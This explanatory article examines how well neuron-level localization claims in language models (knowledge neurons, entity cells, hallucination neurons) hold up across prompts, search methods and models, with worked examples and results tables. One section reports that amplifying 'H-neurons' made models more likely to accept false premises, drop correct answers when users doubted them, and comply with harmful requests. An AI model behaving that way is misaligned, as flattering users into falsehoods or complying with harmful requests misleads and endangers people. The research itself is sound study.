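# How often neuron-level localization claims survive replication on other models and prompts

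## What does it mean to say that a behaviour is located in particular neurons?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of short units (tokens) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what such a network does by studying its internal computations. One of its most common results is a localization claim, which is a claim that a specific behaviour or piece of knowledge, such as recalling a capital city or refusing a dangerous request, depends on a small, specific set of the model's parts.

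The parts are often individual neurons, and there may be very few of them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire in which the model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, that probability stayed at 0.91.

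Safety researchers could use such findings. If a few neurons were responsible for a model's tendency to make things up, a developer could monitor those neurons or reduce their activity. But this would work only if the finding held for questions nobody has tried yet, and usually for the next version of the model as well.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block. Both blocks compute something from the stream and add the result back to it:

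stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Localization depends on this additive structure, because it lets a researcher remove or replace one part's contribution to the sum and see how the answer changes.

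An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from the stream at one token position to the stream at another. The MLP block works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. A neuron has a fixed set of input weights *k*, a bias *b* and a fixed output vector *v*. Given the current stream *x*, it computes a single number, its activation, and adds that multiple of its output vector to the stream:

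activation: a = f(k · x + b)

contribution: a × v

Here *f* is a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with input weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, incoming values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and no bias. The activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. If this neuron's output vector were (2, 0, −1), it would add (1.332, 0, −0.666) to the stream. On another token, its activation might be zero and it would add nothing. The input changes only how much of this fixed vector the neuron adds. Many recent models use a gated version of the MLP, with a second set of input weights, but each neuron still produces one number that scales one fixed vector.

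*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the influential idea that a neuron's input weights act as a key, which matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector as a value, which represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so a name given to a neuron based on one set of texts may not fit another.

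Models have many neurons to choose from. Gemma 3 4B, which is small by current standards, has 348,160, with 10,240 in each of its 34 layers. Some localization claims concern larger components, such as an attention head or a whole MLP block, and others concern circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts and connections that together carry out a task.

### From a set of prompts to a set of neurons

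In most localization studies, researchers start with prompts that differ in the behaviour they produce, such as questions the model answers correctly and questions for which it invents an answer. They run the model on all the prompts, record the activations, and score every neuron.

The simplest score is the activation contrast, which is a neuron's average activation on one group of prompts minus its average on the other. It takes little compute, but a neuron can be very active without affecting the model's output, because a later layer may cancel what it adds.

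Gradient attribution estimates the effect of setting a neuron's activation, *a*, to zero. Let the margin, *m*, be the model's logit (raw score) for the right answer minus its logit for a wrong one. Setting *a* to zero would lower *m* by approximately *a* × ∂*m*/∂*a*. One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every neuron at once. Because the estimate is linear, it can be badly off where *m* does not change linearly with *a*.

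A sparse probe is a small classifier that predicts from neuron activations whether the behaviour will occur. Its training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which drives most of the weights to exactly zero. Researchers then report the neurons with nonzero weights as the location of the behaviour. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) describe a weakness of this method already known from the statistics literature. When several neurons rise and fall together, an L1 penalty tends to keep one or two of them and drop the rest, and the choice is close to arbitrary.

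The researchers then keep the top of the ranking. How many neurons that means is their own decision; Yavuz, for instance, kept 12 per question. Last comes an intervention on the chosen neurons, of which there are three main kinds:

- Ablation removes the neurons' contribution by setting their activations to zero, to their average, or to the values they take on an unrelated prompt.
- Activation patching copies their activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to see whether the output follows.
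- Amplification multiplies their activations, typically by two or more, to see whether the behaviour grows stronger.

A careful study repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. Some studies stop earlier and report only the ranking. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of localization methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), rates the causal evidence from probes as weak and that from interventions as strong, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

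### Three grades of claim

"These neurons are responsible for the behaviour" can mean three quite different things.

**Detection** means the neurons' activations predict the behaviour. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen case with the behaviour higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

**Causal influence** means that changing the neurons changes the behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, divide this into quantities that a study can report. Necessity is the fraction of the model's performance on the behaviour that disappears when the researcher ablates the neurons. Sufficiency is the fraction that remains when the researcher replaces the activations of everything else. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on other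 behaviours. If removing a set of neurons ruins both factual recall and grammar, the set has low specificity.

**Unique localization** means that these neurons carry the behaviour and that few other sets would do so equally well. This is the strongest claim, and it is what people usually understand when they read that a behaviour "is located in" certain neurons.

A set of neurons can pass the tests for detection and causal influence without being unique, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers French questions in French. On a French question, 25 of its neurons switch on together. Each adds 0.2 to the margin in favour of a French answer, and the rest of the model subtracts 4, so the margin is 25 × 0.2 − 4 = +1 and the model answers in French. On an English question, the 25 neurons stay at zero, so the margin is −4 and the model answers in English.

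A researcher now fits a sparse probe, which keeps only ten of the 25 neurons because their activations carry nearly the same information. The ten separate French from English questions perfectly, which establishes detection. Setting them to zero lowers the margin by 2, to −1, and the model switches to English, while removing ten random neurons from elsewhere has no effect. This establishes causal influence, and the necessity score is at its maximum. Yet any other ten of the 25 would have given the same results, and there are 3,268,760 ways to choose ten from 25. Zeroing six would have been enough to cause the switch. The ten are not sufficient either, since patching their activations from a French question into an English one raises the margin only from −4 to −2. Ablation and patching therefore give conflicting results here about whether the ten neurons matter.

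Something like this happens in real models. Yavuz took two-step questions like the *Lion King* one, found 12 neurons per question that could shift the answer under patching, and then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Random neurons never flipped an answer. For some of the questions that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone. This was true of 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. The study used small models and few questions, but it may also have undercounted, because it searched only the 12 chosen neurons and would have missed any alternatives among the many thousands of others.

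### What a replication can change

A second study can depart from the first in several ways, and each tests something different.

| What changes | What stays the same | What could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | The model, down to every weight | The same numbered neurons |
| The method of scoring or intervening | The model and usually the prompts | The same numbered neurons |
| The analyst | The model and the question | The same neurons, or only the same conclusion |
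| The model, to a fine-tuned relative | The weights from which the extra training started | The same numbered neurons, if that training left their roles alone |
| The training seed (the random numbers that set the initial weights) | The architecture and the training data | Function, depth, or the success of the procedure |
| The model, to an independently trained one | Perhaps only the behaviour | Function, depth, or the success of the procedure |

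Testing on "new prompts" can mean anything from rewording the same question to asking a different question of the same type. A set of neurons might account for the behaviour after a rewording but not for a different question.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) distinguishes exact replication, which repeats every step of the original experiment, from conceptual replication, which tests whether the finding holds in a new setting. Repeating an experiment on a different model is therefore conceptual replication. Some projects do both kinds. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) first tries to verify an earlier study's results, then uses a larger model, changes the structure of the prompts and compares subject areas. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failed replication.

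The table treats a fine-tuned relative differently from a new seed because of how neurons get their numbers. Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer and its index within the layer, as in "layer 16, neuron 4,146". The index is arbitrary. An MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a programmer could swap neuron 5 with neuron 900, weights and all, and the network would compute exactly the same function. The formal statement, for any reordering π of the neurons in a layer, appears in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026):

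Σ v_π(j) f(k_π(j) · x + b_π(j)) = Σ v_j f(k_j · x + b_j)

Training also doesn't favour one order of neurons over another. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that if the initial weights within each layer are independent draws from the same distribution, training is equally likely to arrive at any reordering of a given network. So even if two training runs of Gemma 3 4B produced the same neurons in every layer, a particular neuron would have a 1 in 10,240 chance of having the same index in both. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and doesn't reorder the neurons, so it makes sense to compare indices between a model and its fine-tuned version.

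Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point about the numbering of attention heads and proposes other grounds for calling parts of two separately trained models "the same". The parts may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar stage of training, connect to other parts in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. A weaker form of replication is for the same search procedure to find some set of neurons in the new model that predicts and influences the behaviour. That would be evidence for the procedure, but it would leave open whether the two models produce the behaviour in the same way.

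### How much overlap is a lot?

Where indices are comparable, the natural test is to run the search twice and count how many neurons appear both times. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two sets of neurons ranges from 0, when they share none, to 1, when they are identical. If two searches return ten neurons each and four appear in both lists, the lists contain 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 different neurons, so the overlap is 4/16 = 0.25.

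This overlap is far more than chance would produce. Two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would share 10 × 10 / 348,160 neurons on average, or about 0.0003. Four shared neurons is some 14,000 times that, and the probability of sharing four by chance is below one in ten quadrillion. But 0.25 is still poor agreement if both searches are supposed to find the same neurons, since six of the ten neurons on each list are missing from the other.

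The two readings are compatible because the comparison with chance assumes that the search could pick any neuron in the model. Most neurons have nothing to do with the behaviour, and any reasonable search avoids them, which is enough to raise the overlap far above chance. In the invented French example, if a probe picked ten of the 25 interchangeable neurons at random on each of two runs, the two sets would share 10 × 10 / 25 = 4 neurons on average.

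Cavus and colleagues report a real case of this kind. They searched Gemma 3 4B for neurons that predict hallucination, once with general trivia questions and once with biomedical ones, and found sets of ten and eight neurons with four in common (a Jaccard overlap of 0.286). If both sets had been drawn at random from all 348,160 neurons, the probability of such an overlap would be 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. But random draws from a pool of 20 interchangeable neurons would also share four on average.

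## Did the claim that facts are stored in knowledge neurons hold up?

The best-known neuron-level claim about language models comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which reported that about four neurons express a given fact, such as the capital of Ireland, and called them knowledge neurons. Later studies tried the same kind of search on grammar, reworded questions and larger models. They mostly confirm that the neurons have some influence on the answer, but give much less support to the idea that a model stores each fact in its own few neurons.

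### The original search

Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base, an early transformer that fills in blanks, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Each fact linked a subject, a relation and an answer (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and the model had to complete a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

They scored each neuron by integrated gradients, a refinement of gradient attribution that does not assume a linear effect. It moves the activation from zero to its actual value, ā, and averages the gradient along the way:

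score = ā × (average of ∂P/∂a between a = 0 and a = ā)

P is the probability of the right answer, and 20 steps approximate the average. If only this neuron varies, as in the paper's definition, the exact score is P(ā) − P(0), which is how much P would fall without the neuron. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.1.

Some high-scoring neurons may respond to the wording of a prompt rather than the fact. To remove these, the researchers repeated the search on several wordings of each fact, nearly nine on average. They kept a neuron only if it scored more than a fifth of the top score on a set share of the wordings. This share started at 70%, and they raised or lowered it for each relation until facts had between two and five neurons on average.

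The final average was 4.13 neurons, so the small number is partly a result of the search settings. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also reports counts for BERT with the cut-off fixed at 70%. The average ranged from 0.17 neurons for one relation to 29 for another.

Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the right answer could still be the model's top choice. The drop from zeroing is also partly due to how the knowledge neurons were chosen, because the score used to select them tends to be higher for neurons whose removal lowers that probability.

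Other tests were more independent. Dai and colleagues collected new sentences from the web and found that the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when a sentence mentioned both the subject and the answer, compared with 0.019 when it mentioned only the subject. The neurons also looked specific, since two facts about different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, and two facts about the same relation shared 1.23.

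The researchers then tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This is good evidence that the neurons causally influence the model's answers, but about two-thirds of the edits failed.

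### Do the neurons belong to single facts?

The same search also finds small sets of neurons for grammar. Niu and colleagues ran it on BERT with sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the model must choose between "those" and "that". The search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those".

Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that were not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", so the finding carried over to new words. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which appears more often before plurals but can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar, though the two can look alike.

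Zeroing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice. In the most affected of four tests, the share of correct choices fell from 100% to 94.8%. Effects were smaller in LLaMA-2 7B, which the researchers attribute to each neuron contributing less in a larger model. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 47.86% of cases for T5-XL and 1.66% for GPT-J on the same dataset.

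A small retest casts more doubt on the link between neurons and single facts. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the scoring method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the prompts asked about different facts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT.

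Passages that a model can recite nearly word for word offer a cleaner test because they have only one wording to consider. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, collected 505 such passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. For each passage, they used several search methods to pick the top 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the lowest, which is about 1,500 neurons in GPT2-XL, far more than four. They set these neurons to zero, then measured how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model still got right in that passage and in all the others.

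The most effective method learns an on/off switch for every neuron at once, keeping as few neurons on as it can while the model can still reproduce the passage. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing the neurons it found cut accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and 14.7 on other passages. Zeroing the neurons found by integrated gradients cut accuracy by 32.3 and 4.9 points, respectively. Zeroing random neurons made almost no difference.

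The neurons are therefore somewhat specific, since the target loses four to seven times as much as the other passages. But the side effects fall mostly on related text. In GPT2-XL, zeroing the neurons for one mailing address damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the search methods are imprecise or the model uses shared neurons for related passages. If the neurons are shared, no search could find a set specific to one passage.

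### Patterns or knowledge?

Niu and colleagues go further and argue that MLP neurons do not store knowledge at all. Part of their case comes from two new tests of edited models. They ran these tests on ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues that rewrites the weights of a middle MLP block, and did not run them on edits to knowledge neurons. (Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that has proved a poor guide to where edits work.)

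- **Bijective symmetry** applies to relations that pair each item with exactly one other, such as countries and capitals. An edit should hold in both directions. If it makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada" rather than "Italy".
- **Synonymous invariance** means that an edit should survive a change to equivalent words. If it changes the philosopher Anaxagoras's field of work to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist rather than a philosopher.

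ROME changed the answer to the edited prompt in at least 96% of cases. The edits passed the symmetry test only about a quarter of the time in GPT-2 XL and a third of the time in LLaMA-2 7B. They passed the synonym test 52% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 58% of the time in LLaMA-2 7B.

Niu and colleagues argue that anyone who knows a fact also accepts restatements of it, but the edited models often did not. Together with the "scattered" result and the weak effect on final choices, this led them to conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns", which are regularities in which words appear together. The rest of the network also strongly influences the final answer.

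The symmetry test is harsh because the edit did not remove the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, so a model could learn the new capital and still answer "Italy". The synonym test is fairer, and edits failed it nearly half the time. Both tests used the editing method ROME, so they are evidence against the storage of facts in MLP weights generally, and only indirect evidence against the neurons that Dai and colleagues found. Neither test refutes the causal claim, since a neuron can raise the probability of "Dublin" whether or not we call what it stores knowledge.

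### Does a reworded question use the same neurons?

The original method assumed that different wordings of a fact share its true knowledge neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on 27,610 facts in three models. They searched for neurons separately for each wording, then calculated a consistency score for each fact:

consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for any wording

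This score is the Jaccard overlap when there are two wordings. It is lenient when there are more, because a neuron found for only two of nine wordings still counts as shared. A fact needed a score of just 0.1 to count as consistent.

| Model | Consistent facts | Inconsistent facts | Average score of the consistent facts | Inconsistent by all three search methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56% | 44% | 0.21 | 42% |
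| LLaMA2-7b | 40% | 60% | 0.21 | 55% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 16% | 84% | 0.16 | 77% |

All columns except the last use the scoring method of Dai and colleagues. When an algorithm set the cut-off from the data, the shares of inconsistent facts were 59%, 79% and 77%. Even among the consistent facts, about four in five neurons were identified for only one wording.

A low score alone does not refute the original claim. Suppose two neurons turn up for every wording of a fact, and 40 others turn up once each. The score is 2/42, or about 0.05, so the fact counts as inconsistent. Yet the original method's filter would keep only the two stable neurons.

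The search may also miss neurons that matter. Chang and colleagues measured this by training models to memorise a new sentence while allowing only a random 0.1% of neurons to change their output vectors. They then tested how many of the changed neurons each search method found. When integrated gradients was used to select about as many neurons as had changed, it found 54% of them in the smallest GPT-2, but only 14% to 29% in three larger models. Some of the changed neurons may have contributed little to the memory, which would make the search look worse than it was. With a search this incomplete, two wordings could yield different lists even if the model used the same neurons for both. Agreement among the three search methods in the table does little to rule this out, because all three are versions of integrated gradients.

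Chen and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. For inconsistent facts, suppressing or amplifying the neurons shared by the other wordings affected the answer much less than doing the same to the neurons identified for the question's own wording. So these facts did not seem to have a stable set of neurons that the low scores failed to reflect.

Erasing facts gave a similar result. The researchers zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording, then scored how well this erased the fact for that wording and for the others. For inconsistent facts, the scores were 0.50 on the original wording and 0.09 on the others in GPT-2, and 0.34 and 0.04 in LLaMA3-8b. Zeroing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the scores on the other wordings to 0.60 in GPT-2 and 0.40 in LLaMA3-8b, but it badly damaged both models. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary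 text, rose by 202% in GPT-2 and 105% in LLaMA3-8b.

Chen and colleagues propose that, for inconsistent facts, neurons are tied to the wording of the query rather than to the fact itself. Each wording has its own neurons, and the attention blocks select the right ones. They call this hypothesis query localization. As evidence, they weakened the strongest attention scores while the model processed a question. This reduced the activations of that question's neurons and made the right answer less likely, but barely changed the activations of neurons for other wordings.

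Their own editing method suggests that some neurons matter to several wordings of a fact, even for facts classified as inconsistent by the consistency score. The method selects neurons whose scores are high on average and vary little between wordings. Using it to erase inconsistent facts from LLaMA3-8b raised the score on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.30, while perplexity rose by only 9%.

### Neurons for people and places

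Searching for neurons tied to a subject may give more stable results than searching for neurons tied to a fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", which are neurons tied to one entity, such as a person, city or film, across different questions about it.

They took 200 popular entities and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they measured how far each neuron's activation was from its usual level, in standard deviations (z). Each neuron then received a stability score:

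stability = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron that averages 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, but only 10 if its standard deviation is 10. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate cell for that entity.

The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the top neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The researchers multiplied the activation of the neuron for each entity by factors down to −3 and checked whether the model lost facts about that entity without breaking down generally. It did for 131 of the 200 entities. Changing the neuron for Barack Obama reduced recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level but hardly affected recall of facts about Donald Trump.

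They also tested whether a neuron could supply a missing name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the activations at that position to the average over many entities, and then activated the missing entity's neuron. The right answer was among the model's five most likely answers for 63.3% of the 109 questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

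The neurons were also stable across forms of a name. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and "Paris" kept its own neuron across several scripts. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant, rarely changed which neuron was linked to an entity. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test.

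Results were weaker in separately trained models. Qwen3-8B showed the same concentration in early layers but less convincing causal effects. In the other model families, the search still returned candidates, but few of them passed both tests:

| Model | Passed suppression, out of 200 | Of those, passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
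| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Both interventions were strong. A factor of −3 reverses a neuron's usual contribution and triples it, rather than just removing it, so the result is better evidence of causal influence than of necessity. In the activation test, the researchers tried strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the results. They also note that they used one dataset of popular entities, two questions per entity, and measures that mostly check the first token of an answer.

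Some entities share a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, including "Japan" and "Empire of Japan", "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", and "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". The search uses activations at the end of the name, so these neurons may partly track its last word. But "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons, so the last word can't be the whole explanation.

Even the strongest evidence supports a different claim from the original one. Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as access points that help the model identify who or what a question is about, after which other parts of the network supply the facts.

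## What happened when hallucination neurons were tested again?

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent, confident answer that is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that hallucinations can be predicted from the activity of fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons. They also found that amplifying these neurons makes the model more likely to accept false premises and comply with harmful requests. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the study. The prediction result has replicated well on similar questions, but results are mixed on whether the neurons influence behaviour. There is little evidence that hallucination happens in these neurons in particular rather than in many others.

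### How the original study found the neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".

At each token, every neuron received a contribution score, known as CETT:

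score = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the MLP block's whole output

The neuron in the first section's worked example had an activation of 0.666 and an output vector of (2, 0, −1), so it added a vector of length 1.49. If the block's whole output had length 10, the neuron would score 0.149. The score ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes the model towards the right answer can score as high as one that pushes it away from that answer.

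The researchers averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They trained a sparse probe, the L1-penalised classifier from the first section, to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons". To choose the strength of the penalty, they scored several values by adding the classifier's accuracy to the model's TriviaQA performance with the H-neurons suppressed. This favours sets of neurons that the model doesn't need to answer trivia.

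They tested the classifiers on one new answer per question, with equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons. NQ-Open contains general questions from the web, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that do not exist.

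| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
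| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-neurons beat random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where the H-neurons did worse than guessing. The random neurons usually beat guessing too, so part of the signal is available almost anywhere in the model.

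Next, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. All four generally became more common as the factor rose, though not always smoothly. The researchers concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to over-comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. They did not report the same experiment with random neurons, so amplifying any small set might have had a similar effect.

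The last claim was that the neurons originate in pretraining, before the model learns to act as an assistant. Classifiers trained on the finished assistants also predicted hallucination in the corresponding base models, with AUROC well above 0.5 for all six. In most of the models, later training also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. These results are good evidence that the predictive signal exists before instruction tuning, but weaker evidence about causes, since the scaling experiments used only the finished assistants.

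### Detection on similar questions

Nguyen came closest to matching the original result in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, a replication on Gemma 3 4B that he published on his own website. His classifier used 38 neurons and, according to the project's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, correctly classified 76.5% of 780 test examples that did not overlap with the training data, compared with 76.9% in the original study.

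Cavus and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. For Gemma, classifiers using four to nine neurons reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma scored lower on all three (0.735, 0.955 and 0.612). These results support the detection claim, but the labels differ from those in the original study. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect answers, so a question the model declined all ten times would count as a hallucination. Their classifiers may have partly learned to recognise refusals.

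Cavus and colleagues also report larger "gaps" than the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two gaps measure different things. Theirs is AUROC minus 0.5, which is 0.311 for Gemma on TriviaQA. The original gap of 0.149 is the accuracy of the H-neurons minus that of random neurons (76.9% − 62.0%). They attribute the original figures to a different model family, but all three figures match the original results for Gemma-3-4B.

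A fairer comparison uses the replication's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on true and false answers. For Gemma, it was 71.2% on TriviaQA, 62.9% on NQ-Open and 91.6% on BioASQ. The original study's figures were 76.9%, 70.7% and 71.0%, so only the BioASQ result was higher in the replication. The studies filtered their questions differently, so even this comparison is rough.

### From trivia to law, sentiment and code

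Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether a classifier trained on one domain works on another. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains, training a classifier on each domain and testing it on all six. Their contribution score did not divide by the block's output, but the rest of the search was similar.

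Average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. AUROC fell for all five models, by between 0.160 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.294 (Phi-3.5-mini). The table averages the results over the five models.

| Domain | Task | Trained on the same domain | Trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a trivia question | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Law | Choose a case's legal holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.582 |
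| Finance | Classify the sentiment of a financial text | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | Answer a four-option school science question | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Morality | Make a two-way moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code | Decide whether code has a security flaw | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including errors that don't invent a fact, such as labeling a financial sentence "neutral" when the correct label is "positive." Their result is better described as a failure to predict errors across tasks.

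In tasks with two or three possible answers, a classifier could also do well just by detecting which answer the model gave. Suppose a model calls 100 acts unacceptable and is wrong about 40 of them, then calls 100 acts acceptable and is wrong about 10. A detector that flags every "unacceptable" verdict as an error would have an AUROC of 0.70, even if it had no information about the model's knowledge or confidence. On another task, where most errors occur on the opposite answer, the same detector could score below 0.5.

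This might explain some of the study's strange results. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, which means it tended to rank correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as interference between mechanisms. They also suggest that law and science share reasoning processes, because transfer between them was unusually good (0.698 and 0.722), but these are also the only two multiple-choice knowledge tests in the set. Some cells are also small, with as few as 26 test examples.

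Transfer can be much better when the subject changes but the task stays the same. Cavus and colleagues found that a classifier trained on Gemma's trivia answers reached 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The change in task therefore probably explains part of the drop that Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to domain.

Differences in the source text may not fully explain why hallucination detectors transfer poorly. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B write academic references and trained a separate classifier to detect errors in each field, such as authors, title or year. The classifiers read the model's hidden states rather than individual neurons. They scored 0.812 to 0.922 on their own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, even though all the fields came from the same references.

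### Why the search can return different neurons

A classifier can work well even if its choice of neurons is partly arbitrary. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, explain why this happens with an L1 penalty. Suppose two neurons always have identical scores. The classifier's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, so if the best sum is 3, it could use any of these splits:

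| Weights | L1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | L2 penalty (sum of squared weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

All three make the same predictions and have the same L1 penalty, so nothing in the data favours one neuron over the other. An L2 penalty is lowest only when the two neurons share the weight equally. Real neurons are rarely identical, but when two are very similar, small quirks of the training sample can determine which one an L1 penalty keeps.

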